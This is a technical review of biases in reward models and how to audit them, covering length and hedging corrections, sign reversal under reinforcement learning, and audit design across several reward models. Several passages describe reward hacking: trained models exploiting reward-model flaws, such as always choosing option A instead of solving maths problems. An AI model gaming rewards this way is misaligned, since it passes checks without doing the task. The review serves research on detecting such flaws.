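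The best projection strength also differs between models. Fein and colleagues projected out the directions for "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, then measured the correlation between each model's preferred confidence level and whether it had picked the right answer. At a strength of 1, the correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.350 to 0.129 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's preferred level already tracked correctness fairly well, so the projection probably removed useful information. At a strength of 1.5, none of the five correlations exceeded 0.06.

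Making a reward model more neutral on length did not always lead to better answers. When the AllenAI model picked the best of 64 answers to open-ended prompts, the projection moved its correlation between reward and length from −0.061 to −0.011, but the corrected model's picks won only 46.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with the uncorrected model's picks. The other four models improved, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%.

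### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues kept the training pairs but changed how much each one counts. Their method, called patterning, estimates how each pair affects a behaviour that a benchmark can measure:

1. They train a reward model in the usual way.
2. They sample many slightly altered versions of its weights, and record each version's loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench.
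3. They calculate how these losses vary together. If versions that do worse on a training pair also do worse on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy.
4. They solve for the pair weights that should produce a chosen change in the benchmark losses, then train a new model with those weights.

The quantity in the third step is the susceptibility. For a training pair $z$ with loss $\ell_z$, average training loss $L$ and benchmark loss $\phi$, it is

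$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_z - L\big].$$

A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. Collecting the values in a matrix $\chi$, with one row for each benchmark loss, gives the weight of pair $j$ as

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j,$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix and $d\mu$ is the desired change. Wang and colleagues chose $(2, -1, -2)$, which asks for a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower one on normal and hard ones. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

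With Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, and accuracy on easy ones fell by 14.0 points, from 87.6% to 73.6%. The drop on easy comparisons is largely intended, because a model with no preference about style would score the same on easy, normal and hard comparisons. Removing the preference should therefore move easy and hard accuracy towards normal accuracy, which barely changed. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

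The overall figures combine very different results. The next table shows easy accuracy minus hard accuracy, which is positive when a model favours the richer style.

| Type of prompt | Before (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 |
| Maths | 67.3 | 42.1 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 |
| Safe requests that a model should answer | 21.4 | −36.9 |

The same reweighting removed the preference for longer answers in chat, left it unchanged in code and reversed it for safe requests. Wang and colleagues traced much of the reversal to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favor of an answer at least twice as long. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27, apparently because they looked like examples of length bias. When the researchers reset the weights to 1 and retrained, the drop in accuracy on easy comparisons for safe requests shrank from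 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the overall gain on hard comparisons remained. The pairs had taught the model to prefer useful answers to refusals, as well as long answers to short ones.

A simpler reweighting by length alone did worse. It overcorrected, raising accuracy on hard comparisons above accuracy on easy ones, and lost much more on RewardBench 2. A more detailed target, with separate losses for each type of prompt, nearly eliminated the damage on safe requests, but it gained less on hard comparisons (10.2 points) and lost more on RewardBench 2 (4.3 points). All the RM-Bench gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used that benchmark both to set the weights and to measure the result.

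Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on high-end GPUs, so Wang and colleagues also tried the data weights computed for Gemma 2 9B on other base models. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only by 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Before the reweighting, all four base models had learned much the same style preference from the same pairs. Reweighting removed most of that preference in the Gemma models but little of it in Llama, so a correction that works on one base model may leave another almost as biased as before.

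## What fixed test responses cannot show about training

Most of the evidence, including the RM-Bench results, comes from fixed sets of test responses. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers throughout training, and by the end their mix can be very different from the test responses. This mix is called the policy-induced distribution ("policy" is the usual term for a language model in training). Training with a reward model can therefore make a language model hedge more, even if the reward model scores the hedged version lower in every test pair.

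### How training can reverse a measured sign

Under the earlier formula for the ideal result, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as exponential tilting of the starting model. The outcome therefore depends on how likely each response was before training as well as on the reward.

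Take a reward model that adds 1 point for a long answer and deducts 0.4 points for a hedge, and let $\beta = 1$. Suppose the starting model hedges mostly in its long answers.

| Type of answer | Share before | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged | 40% | 0.6 | 1.82 | 49.7% |
| Long, plain | 10% | 1.0 | 2.72 | 18.5% |
| Short, hedged | 10% | −0.4 | 0.67 | 4.6% |
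| Short, plain | 40% | 0 | 1.00 | 27.3% |

Hedging rises from 50% to 54% of answers, although every hedge lowers the reward by 0.4 points. It falls from 80% to 73% among long answers and from 20% to 14% among short ones, but training also makes long answers more common, and most of the hedges are in long answers. Whether hedging rises or falls overall can also depend on the strength of training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that a difference in reward has more effect when the KL penalty is smaller. With $\beta = 0.25$, hedging falls to 43%.

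If a developer removes the extra point for length, hedging ends up at 40% instead of 54% with $\beta = 1$. Counterfactual pairs do not reveal this change, because the penalty for a hedge is 0.4 points both before and after the correction. If the starting model had hedged mostly in short answers, with the shares swapped, the same correction would have raised hedging from 27% to 40%.

The reward model's scores may also become less accurate as the responses change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more data of the original kind may not help. If a reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, its best fit depends on which responses it learns from, so the best fit for the original responses is generally not the best for the new ones. Scoring errors can also affect training when the responses don't change much. *Optimizing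 the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer can already make large errors on ordinary responses, and training can make the overrated ones more common.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when a developer corrects for length during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, this algorithm samples a group of answers, here four, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a length penalty:

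$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. At $\lambda = 8$, an extra 50 tokens cost 4 points.

The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets. For TriviaQA, the model answers trivia questions in its own words and gives a probability that each answer is right. The last row is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

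| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
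| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions held steady. On TriviaQA, however, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 15 points while stated confidence rose. Training without the penalty barely changed any of the TriviaQA figures, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU accuracy would have thought the correction had worked. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, showed no clear trend (58%, 65% and 60%).

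Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure shifted from length to confidence. A length penalty discourages hedges because they make answers longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher even without the penalty. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, which would lower the score by roughly 0.7 points at $\lambda = 8$.

The figures support only part of this explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of the 19 added points came from lower accuracy. A stated confidence of 90% is no shorter than one of 60%, so the penalty does not directly favor the higher number. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to confident answers from the trained models, and the cause of the drop in accuracy is unclear.

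The strongest penalty was also severe. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little growth to correct. With $\lambda = 4$, answers were about as long as before training, and the drop in TriviaQA accuracy was within the margin of error. The clear harm came at $\lambda = 8$, which made answers much shorter than the starting model's. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can cause damage that a multiple-choice test misses, but weaker evidence that a moderate one would.

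### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify such results by comparing two language models trained from the same starting point, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version. They measure the change in true reward, $\Delta J$, and the change in the average level of each unwanted feature that the correction did not target, $\Delta_j$.

| Outcome | Other unwanted features | True reward |
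|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | No change | Rises |
| Contaminated success | At least one changes | Rises |
| Bias substitution | At least one changes | Stays the same or falls |
| Overcorrection | No change | Falls |
| No effect | No change | Stays the same |

They classify the $\lambda = 8$ run as harmful bias substitution, with TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as the unwanted feature. Contaminated success is easy to mistake for successful mitigation because the overall improvement hides the new problem.

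Overcorrection here includes more than a preference that changes sign. It can happen because the correction is too strong, or because the feature was partly useful and removing any of its reward does harm. Length, for example, often has some value because a fuller answer can help the reader. A developer can distinguish the two causes by retraining with different fractions of the correction. If some fraction raises true reward above its uncorrected level, the full correction was too strong; otherwise, the feature was probably worth rewarding.

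The outcome can also depend on which responses a developer uses to estimate the correction. In a simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward that depended on a feature and its square, so the reward's slope was negative at low levels of the feature and positive at higher ones. The estimated slope was −1.40 for audit responses centred on a feature level of −1.5, and +1.00 for responses centred on 0. With the same reward model and starting language model, subtracting the first estimate raised true reward by 0.14, and another unwanted feature also changed. Subtracting the second estimate lowered true reward by 0.10.

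### Why audit scores cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the audit distribution alone can always distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true reward of every audit response. Such scores include ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and the regression weights described earlier.

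The proof uses four cases with identical audits but different outcomes. Each response has three properties, which we can call length ($y_1$), confidence ($y_2$) and quality ($y_3$). The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model gives $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$. The correction subtracts $y_1$. In the audit responses, the three properties are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

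The four starting language models also produce normally distributed properties with mean 0 and variance 1, but in their responses length can be correlated with confidence ($\rho_{12}$) and with quality ($\rho_{13}$). For a reward with weights $c$ and a starting model with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, ideal training moves the average response to $\Sigma c/\beta$. The correction changes the weights from $(1, 1, 1)$ to $(0, 1, 1)$, so the changes in average confidence and true reward are

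$$\Delta_2 = -\frac{\rho_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{\rho_{13}}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the four cases are:

| $\rho_{12}$ | $\rho_{13}$ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

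Removing the reward for length improves quality if the starting model's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. All four cases use the same audit responses, reward model and correction, so every audit score is the same across them.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Training reaches the ideal result given by the formula.
- Rewards and features stay within finite limits on the starting model's responses. Normal distributions have no such limits, so the proof cuts them off at a large value.
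- No feature in the audit set is an exact weighted sum of the others.
- Each feature can change while the others stay fixed, which is doubtful for exclamation marks and length.

The proof shows that audits can fail in this way, but it doesn't show that they usually do. It also applies only when the audit responses differ from the starting model's own. An auditor who samples from the starting model and knows $\beta$ can estimate the averages after training, without training the model, by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$.

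That shortcut fails when training favours responses that are rare at the start. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10 points higher than the rest, and $\beta = 1$. Ideal training multiplies the relative weight of such answers by about 22,000, so they would make up 69% of the output. Yet a sample of 1,000 answers from the starting model would include none of them about nine times in ten.

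Even when the starting model is fixed, changing the scale of a reward model's scores alters the strength of training but leaves the rankings of responses the same.

### Which added measurements are enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor can identify the outcome from the responses of the two trained language models, one for the original reward model and one for the corrected version, if the auditor can measure true reward and every relevant unwanted feature. The proof is short because the changes in these quantities between the two models define the outcomes. With real samples, the auditor treats changes smaller than the margin of error as zero.

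Both conditions are hard to meet. Developers usually can't measure true reward directly, so they rely on a stand-in such as TriviaQA accuracy or a judge's preferences. MMLU would have been a poor stand-in for the GRPO experiment because its scores hardly moved. Nobody has a complete list of unwanted features either. A test that covers length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out substitution among those three, but the pressure could still have moved to a feature the test doesn't cover.

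### Published corrections under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections, Huang and colleagues' method and Fein and colleagues' null-space projection, on the panel of five reward models. They used best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval prompts instead of training. The table gives the results for Huang and colleagues' method, which had nearly removed the correlation between length and reward across prompts.

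| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | Within-prompt correlation, after | Win rate against no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |

Even the within-prompt correlation did not predict which corrected models would choose better answers. After correction, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had both the strongest preference for short answers and the highest win rate. The projection did better overall, though not for the AllenAI model. On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the chosen answers was 62.1% without correction, 61.2% with Huang and colleagues' method and 62.8% with the projection.

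These differences are small, and the win rate is sensitive to length even after adjustment. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which this kind of win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length a language model was told to write changed. They also did not measure other unwanted features in the selected answers, so they can't tell whether the failures came from overcorrection or substitution.

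Lamparth and colleagues' survey of 30 published works on bias mitigation found the same gap. Five works had evidence that true reward fell in at least one setting, but for two of them (the corrections just described) the evidence came from the survey team's own tests. Another 12 reported better results from the trained or selected responses but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the effect on true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the resulting language model's answers.

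Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the training data led to one of the clearer failures. In tests by Bu and colleagues, a GPT-4o judge picked the resulting language model's answers in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 45%. The balanced version's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. Many of the 12 works with better results may still describe successful corrections, since missing measurements are not evidence of failure.

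### How often the gap matters

Audit scores do help predict the results of training. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a language model against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models of similar accuracy could still produce quite different outcomes. These correlations concern overall quality, so they don't show how well an audit predicts changes in hedging or length.

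A measurement made before training can also remain accurate during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using a judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct as the reward. Over 100 steps and 25,600 sampled answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, with no sign that the model had learned to exploit the judge. The questions had known answers and the reward was calibrated for correctness, so a reward model trained on general preferences may be less stable.

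An audit can also find a bias that the language model never learns in training, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy caution. Suppose one answer in a million has triple spaces between words, and the triple spaces raise the reward by 0.41, as they did on one set of prompts. With $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training would raise their frequency to only about 60 in a million. With $\beta = 0.02$, the setting in the GRPO experiment, it would put them in nearly every answer. But a training algorithm can reinforce only the answers it samples, and a run that samples 10,000 answers from the starting model has about a 1% chance of including at least one with triple spaces.

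*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats a flaw in a reward model as important if the training method can both produce the behaviour the flaw rewards and favour it. Hedges, lists and long answers are common before training, so they are unlikely to be too rare for biases about them to matter.

The same shortcut can affect language models differently. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training models on maths questions whose correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the full reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. When the correct answer could appear in any position, some trained models still chose A almost every time, while others, including larger Qwen2.5 models, kept solving the problems. Neither a model's size alone nor its accuracy before training reliably predicted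 whether it would take the shortcut.

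## How to design a bias audit across several reward models

An audit that compares reward models has to score the same edited responses with every model. The wording of a feature, the prompts, the rewriting model and the selection of reward models can each change the result, so an auditor should settle them before looking at any scores. A workable order is:

1. Choose the features and define each one as a specific edit.
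2. Write several wordings of each feature.
3. Choose prompts by topic.
4. Make the edits and check them.
5. Choose the standard that separates a preference from a bias.
6. Choose the reward models.
7. Run the tests, with rules fixed in advance for calling a sign positive, negative or unclear.
8. Report every sign, then check it on the responses that each reward model selects.

### Features and their wordings

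"Confidence" is too broad to test, so the audit should use specific edits that anyone can repeat, such as adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the answer. Each feature needs at least four or five such edits, from mild to strong, because people rely far more on mildly hedged answers than on heavily hedged ones. The results for each edit should be kept separate, because an average could hide the fact that four hedges lower the reward and a fifth raises it.

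The opposite feature needs its own test. A reward model that penalises hedging may also penalise "I'm 100% certain", as OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model does.

Two controls make the results easier to interpret. One is the neutral opener suggested earlier, with as many words as the hedge. The other is an edit that should clearly lower the reward, such as replacing a correct number with a wrong one. If the reward doesn't fall, the model can't judge these answers, and how it scores hedges on right and wrong answers is weak evidence about calibration.

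### Searching for features that nobody listed

A hand-written list covers only what the auditor already suspects, and few people would suspect triple spaces. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues found that preference with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate features and keeps the most promising. They applied it to Skywork-Llama-8B:

1. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests for medical advice, and had language models generate user prompts for each.
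2. Six language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.
3. Another language model saw several answers to one prompt with their scores reversed, so that the best-rewarded answers looked like the worst. It listed features that were more common in the answers with low displayed scores. The reversal encouraged it to look for faults.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrote answers to add each candidate feature. The researchers measured the mean reward difference and how often an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with the feature.
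5. They kept the candidates with the best combinations of a high reward difference and a low judge win rate.
6. A language model wrote four variations of each survivor, and the process returned to step 4. The main search ran for five rounds.
7. The finalists faced new prompts and three rewriting models. The researchers removed duplicates and features that people would not mind, then ran a last test on prompts that no earlier step had used.

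Seventeen candidate features from seven of the 20 topics reached the last test, and ten passed. A feature passed if it raised the reward and the judge preferred responses without it, with both effects statistically significant. The table shows six of the 17, with the change in reward for each rewriting model.

| Feature added | Topic | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Held up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
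| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 | Yes |
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 | Yes |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80 | +3.20 | +2.46 | Yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.96 | +0.93 | +0.88 | No, the judge was indifferent |
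| Long, multi-sentence bullet points | TikTok ideas | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 | No, the reward effect was not significant |

The success rate was higher when counting only whether a feature raised the reward. Thirteen of the 17 features clearly did, but the judge showed no clear dislike for three of those. This reward model does favor "Hope this helps!", whether or not that is a bias.

GPT-5 mini's rewrites gave the largest reward increase for 12 of the 17 features, whereas about six would be expected by chance. The search had used only that rewriter, so it probably favoured features that GPT-5 mini adds in a way that the reward model scores highly. The clearest case is long bullet points, which raised the reward by 6.37 with GPT-5 mini but only 0.27 with Claude Haiku. An auditor who had used only GPT-5 mini would have reported them as the strongest bias.

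The history of the triple-space feature shows how much depends on the exact wording.

| Round | Feature | Mean reward difference | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

All four features could be described as "careless typing", but an auditor testing for that would get a negative score with doubled words and a positive score with extra spaces. The features are related, but they are not different wordings of one feature, and each figure comes from a different small batch of prompts. Triple spaces scored +0.41 in their batch but at least +1.00 in the final test, so the gap between the last two rows may be noise.

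Repeated rounds plausibly help, but the researchers ran each set-up only once. With 320 candidates in every set-up, five rounds did better than three, and three did better than proposing all the candidates at once. The researchers also planted known preferences in a reward model's scores. The first step found a planted preference most often when some of the sampled answers had the preferred feature and others did not, so rare features may emerge only through later variations.

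An auditor could instead search for features that lower the reward but that the judge prefers. This would reveal unwarranted penalties, such as a penalty for a useful hedge. Wang and colleagues also point out that the method works for any two models, so an auditor could replace the judge with a second reward model and search directly for features on which the two reward models disagree.

### Explaining single decisions and testing patterns by program

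*RewardExplainer* starts from individual decisions instead of a topic. It trains a small language model to explain why a particular reward model scored one response above another. The small model first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes many explanations for each pair, and the two-way test of adding and removing the behaviour sorts them into successes and failures. Direct preference optimisation on these two groups trains the small model to produce successful explanations more often.

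With Qwen3-4B as the explainer, 48.4% of explanations for the reward model FsfairX passed both halves of the test after this training, up from 32.3% after imitation. GPT-4o reached 35.6%. More than half of the trained model's explanations still failed, so they are candidates to check in an audit, not findings. Each reward model also needs its own explainer, trained on that reward model's scores.

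*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, which sort texts into categories, and describes each candidate in computer code. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns as short expressions that are true or false of any text, such as whether it contains the word "never". The program runs every expression on the whole dataset and keeps those that go with a particular label, first in one part of the data and then in another. A pattern in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it, so the last step edits the pattern out of some texts and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

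Ravuru and Srivastava tested two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in the data, and RoBERTa relied on six. Two models can therefore learn different shortcuts from the same data, which is a reason to test every feature on every model. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2 for patterns, but they ran only the steps that examine data, so the results do not show what any reward model rewards.

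Code works well for defining formatting and fixed phrases, because the same expression that defines the feature can check whether an edit added it. It works poorly for tone. The searches by Wang and colleagues and by He and colleagues can use a verbal description such as "assertive advice", but they need a language model to judge whether a response fits it.

A fourth route starts with the training data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a language model's internal features to find concepts that differ significantly between preferred and rejected responses. They also rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in two training datasets to show a trait such as overconfidence or formality, which was enough to teach Llama-3.1-8B that trait. So even an imbalance in a small part of the data is worth listing as a candidate.

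Whatever the search method, an auditor should pool the candidate biases found for all the reward models and test each one on every model. Otherwise, a difference between models may only reflect where the auditor searched. Wang and colleagues searched only Skywork's reward models because the judge was expensive, so the signs of their ten biases in other developers' models remain unknown.

### Prompts by topic

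Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 examples each. The table shows six of them, with margins of error.

| Topic | Mean reward difference |
|---|---|
| Affirming a conspiracy theory | +2.37 ± 0.24 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 ± 0.31 |
| High school maths | −1.42 ± 0.24 |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
| Drafting a workplace email | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

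The extra spaces clearly raised the score on 11 topics and clearly lowered it on seven, while the direction was unclear on two. The average effect over all 20 is about +0.07, so an audit that pooled the prompts would have found almost nothing, even though the spaces strongly affect the score on most topics. Pooling can also hide the effects of ordinary formatting, since the same reward model scores lists higher in how-to guides but not on a broad mix of prompts.

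An audit should therefore report a sign for each topic, using at least 200 pairs per topic. The topics should match what the language model's users will ask. For hedging, the topics should include both questions with a short known answer and questions, such as medical ones, where a hedge can be informative. If a developer needs one overall figure, the audit should weight each topic by its expected share of use, since equal weights would count emails and conspiracy theories equally.

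### Making and checking the edits

A program should make the edit wherever possible, because it can delete asterisks or insert a fixed hedge without changing anything else. For features that only a language model can edit, three rewriters from different developers are better than one, as the +6.37 for long bullet points shows. Rewriting each response twice, as RATE does, cancels out side effects that are the same whether the feature is added or removed.

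To check for unintended changes, Wang and colleagues gave a language model pairs of original and rewritten responses and asked it to name the difference, without telling it which feature the rewrite was meant to change. A second model rated how well each answer matched the intended feature, and 93% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. If the first model's answer is a different feature, such as "more detailed", the edit probably changed more than it should.

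That check doesn't catch everything. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to sneak into a concert and the original response is "I can't fulfill that request." The rewrite adds a sentence about mistakes that get people caught, which takes the response from 5 words to 29. The reward model may score the rewrite higher because of the advice on avoiding detection, or it may do the same for any refusal longer than five words. Both explanations are also possible for the suggestion to see a mental health professional, because some of the original responses were only "I can't help with that." Adding an unrelated sentence of equal length to the same refusals would separate the two explanations.

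An audit should also add each feature to responses that lack it and remove it from responses that have it, because a feature often fits its context better when the original writer chose it than when it was added later.

### Choosing the standard for a bias

The right standard for judging a reward model's preferences depends on the feature. Correctness is the most useful standard for hedging, so the test needs both right and wrong answers to the same questions. For length and formatting, human votes on the same edited pairs are a better guide. These votes should be collected separately for each topic, because readers may want lists in a recipe but not in a condolence letter.

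An LLM judge costs less than human raters, but its verdict can depend on which model edited the responses. When Wang and colleagues tested encouragement to gather evidence as a feature, their judge preferred the version with it in 32% of the pairs edited by GPT-5 mini, 55% of those edited by Claude Haiku and 11% of those edited by Grok. On Claude Haiku's rewrites alone, the feature would not have counted as a bias. Because a judge may share the reward models' preferences, an auditor who relies on one should compare its verdicts with human votes on a sample of pairs for every feature.

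The audit should record which answers each reward model favours separately from any judgement about whether it should favour them. People who disagree about whether answers should be shorter can then still agree on which reward models favour short ones.

### Choosing the reward models

An auditor might want to know how widely a sign holds, or what causes it. These questions call for different sets of models.

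An audit of how widely a bias's sign holds should use models that are as unrelated as possible. If $k$ independent models had random signs, they would all agree with probability $2^{1-k}$, which is 1 in 16 for five models and falls below 5% only with six. Models that share training data are not independent. If each of two pipelines gave all its models the same random sign, eight models from those pipelines would all agree half the time.

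To find out what causes a sign, the models should be related in a planned way. The simplest grid uses two preference datasets, two base models and two training objectives, such as the Bradley–Terry loss and direct preference optimisation, in every combination. That makes eight models. Suppose the skew rates for longer answers, averaged over the two objectives, came out like this:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
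|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 70% | 35% |
| Qwen base | 65% | 40% |

Changing the dataset moves the skew rate by 30 points on average and reverses its sign with both base models. Changing the base model moves it by 5 points, in opposite directions for the two datasets, so the dataset would be the likely cause. Training each combination with two or three random seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance. The base model is a separate factor in the grid because Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some of their values from it.

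Public models fill only parts of such a grid. The three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested differ only in their base model. The full Skywork-Reward-V2 series by Liu and colleagues is built on four Qwen3 and three Llama base models, and includes a second version of Skywork-Llama-8B trained on 40 million pairs. Running the test of verbose maths answers on both versions would vary the data while holding the base model fixed, which was not possible with the panel.

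### When to call a sign clear

Suppose a reward model prefers the version with a feature in 60 of 100 pairs. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ the number of pairs and $z = 1.96$, a standard 95% interval for the true rate is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The range is roughly 50% to 69%, so the evidence for a positive sign is borderline. An auditor needs about 200 pairs to detect a true rate of 60% four times out of five, and nearly 800 to detect a true rate of 55% as often.

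The formula assumes the pairs are independent, but pairs made by editing the same response are not. If each of $n/m$ responses appears in $m$ pairs whose results have correlation $\rho$, the $n$ pairs give about as much information as $n/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For example, adding five different hedges, one at a time, to each of 100 responses makes 500 pairs, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to about 167 independent pairs.

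Audits also involve many tests. Five features, four topics and eight models make 160. If no model had any preference, a 5% threshold would still produce about eight signs. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.0003, which makes even one false sign unlikely but misses many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ravuru and Srivastava use, instead limits the expected share of false signs among those reported. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

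$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and accepts the first $k$ signs. Take five tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, and $\alpha = 0.05$. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts four signs. Bonferroni would accept only the first.

Wang and colleagues required each feature to have support from at least two of their three rewriting models. They took the second-smallest of the three p-values, doubled it and multiplied the result by 17, the number of candidates. Because the rule doesn't require support from all three models, the encouragement to gather evidence passed despite its −0.17 with Grok.

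An auditor should also split the prompts at random into two halves before testing, keeping all the edits of one response in the same half. If a feature has no effect, the chance that both halves give a significant result in the same direction is 0.05 × 0.025, or about 1 in 800. Getting the same direction in both halves without significance is much weaker evidence, since that happens half the time by chance. Features found by a search must be tested on data the search did not use. Among 320 candidates with no effect, about 16 would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the search would keep them.

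These rules classify each result as positive, negative or "no clear sign". A result is positive or negative if the skew rate remains significant after correction for multiple tests, the mean reward difference is clearly in the same direction, and both halves of the data agree on that direction. All other results have no clear sign. For those, the interval shows whether the preference is weak or the test was too small. For example, 50 wins in 100 pairs give a range of 40% to 60%, while 5,000 in 10,000 give 49% to 51%.

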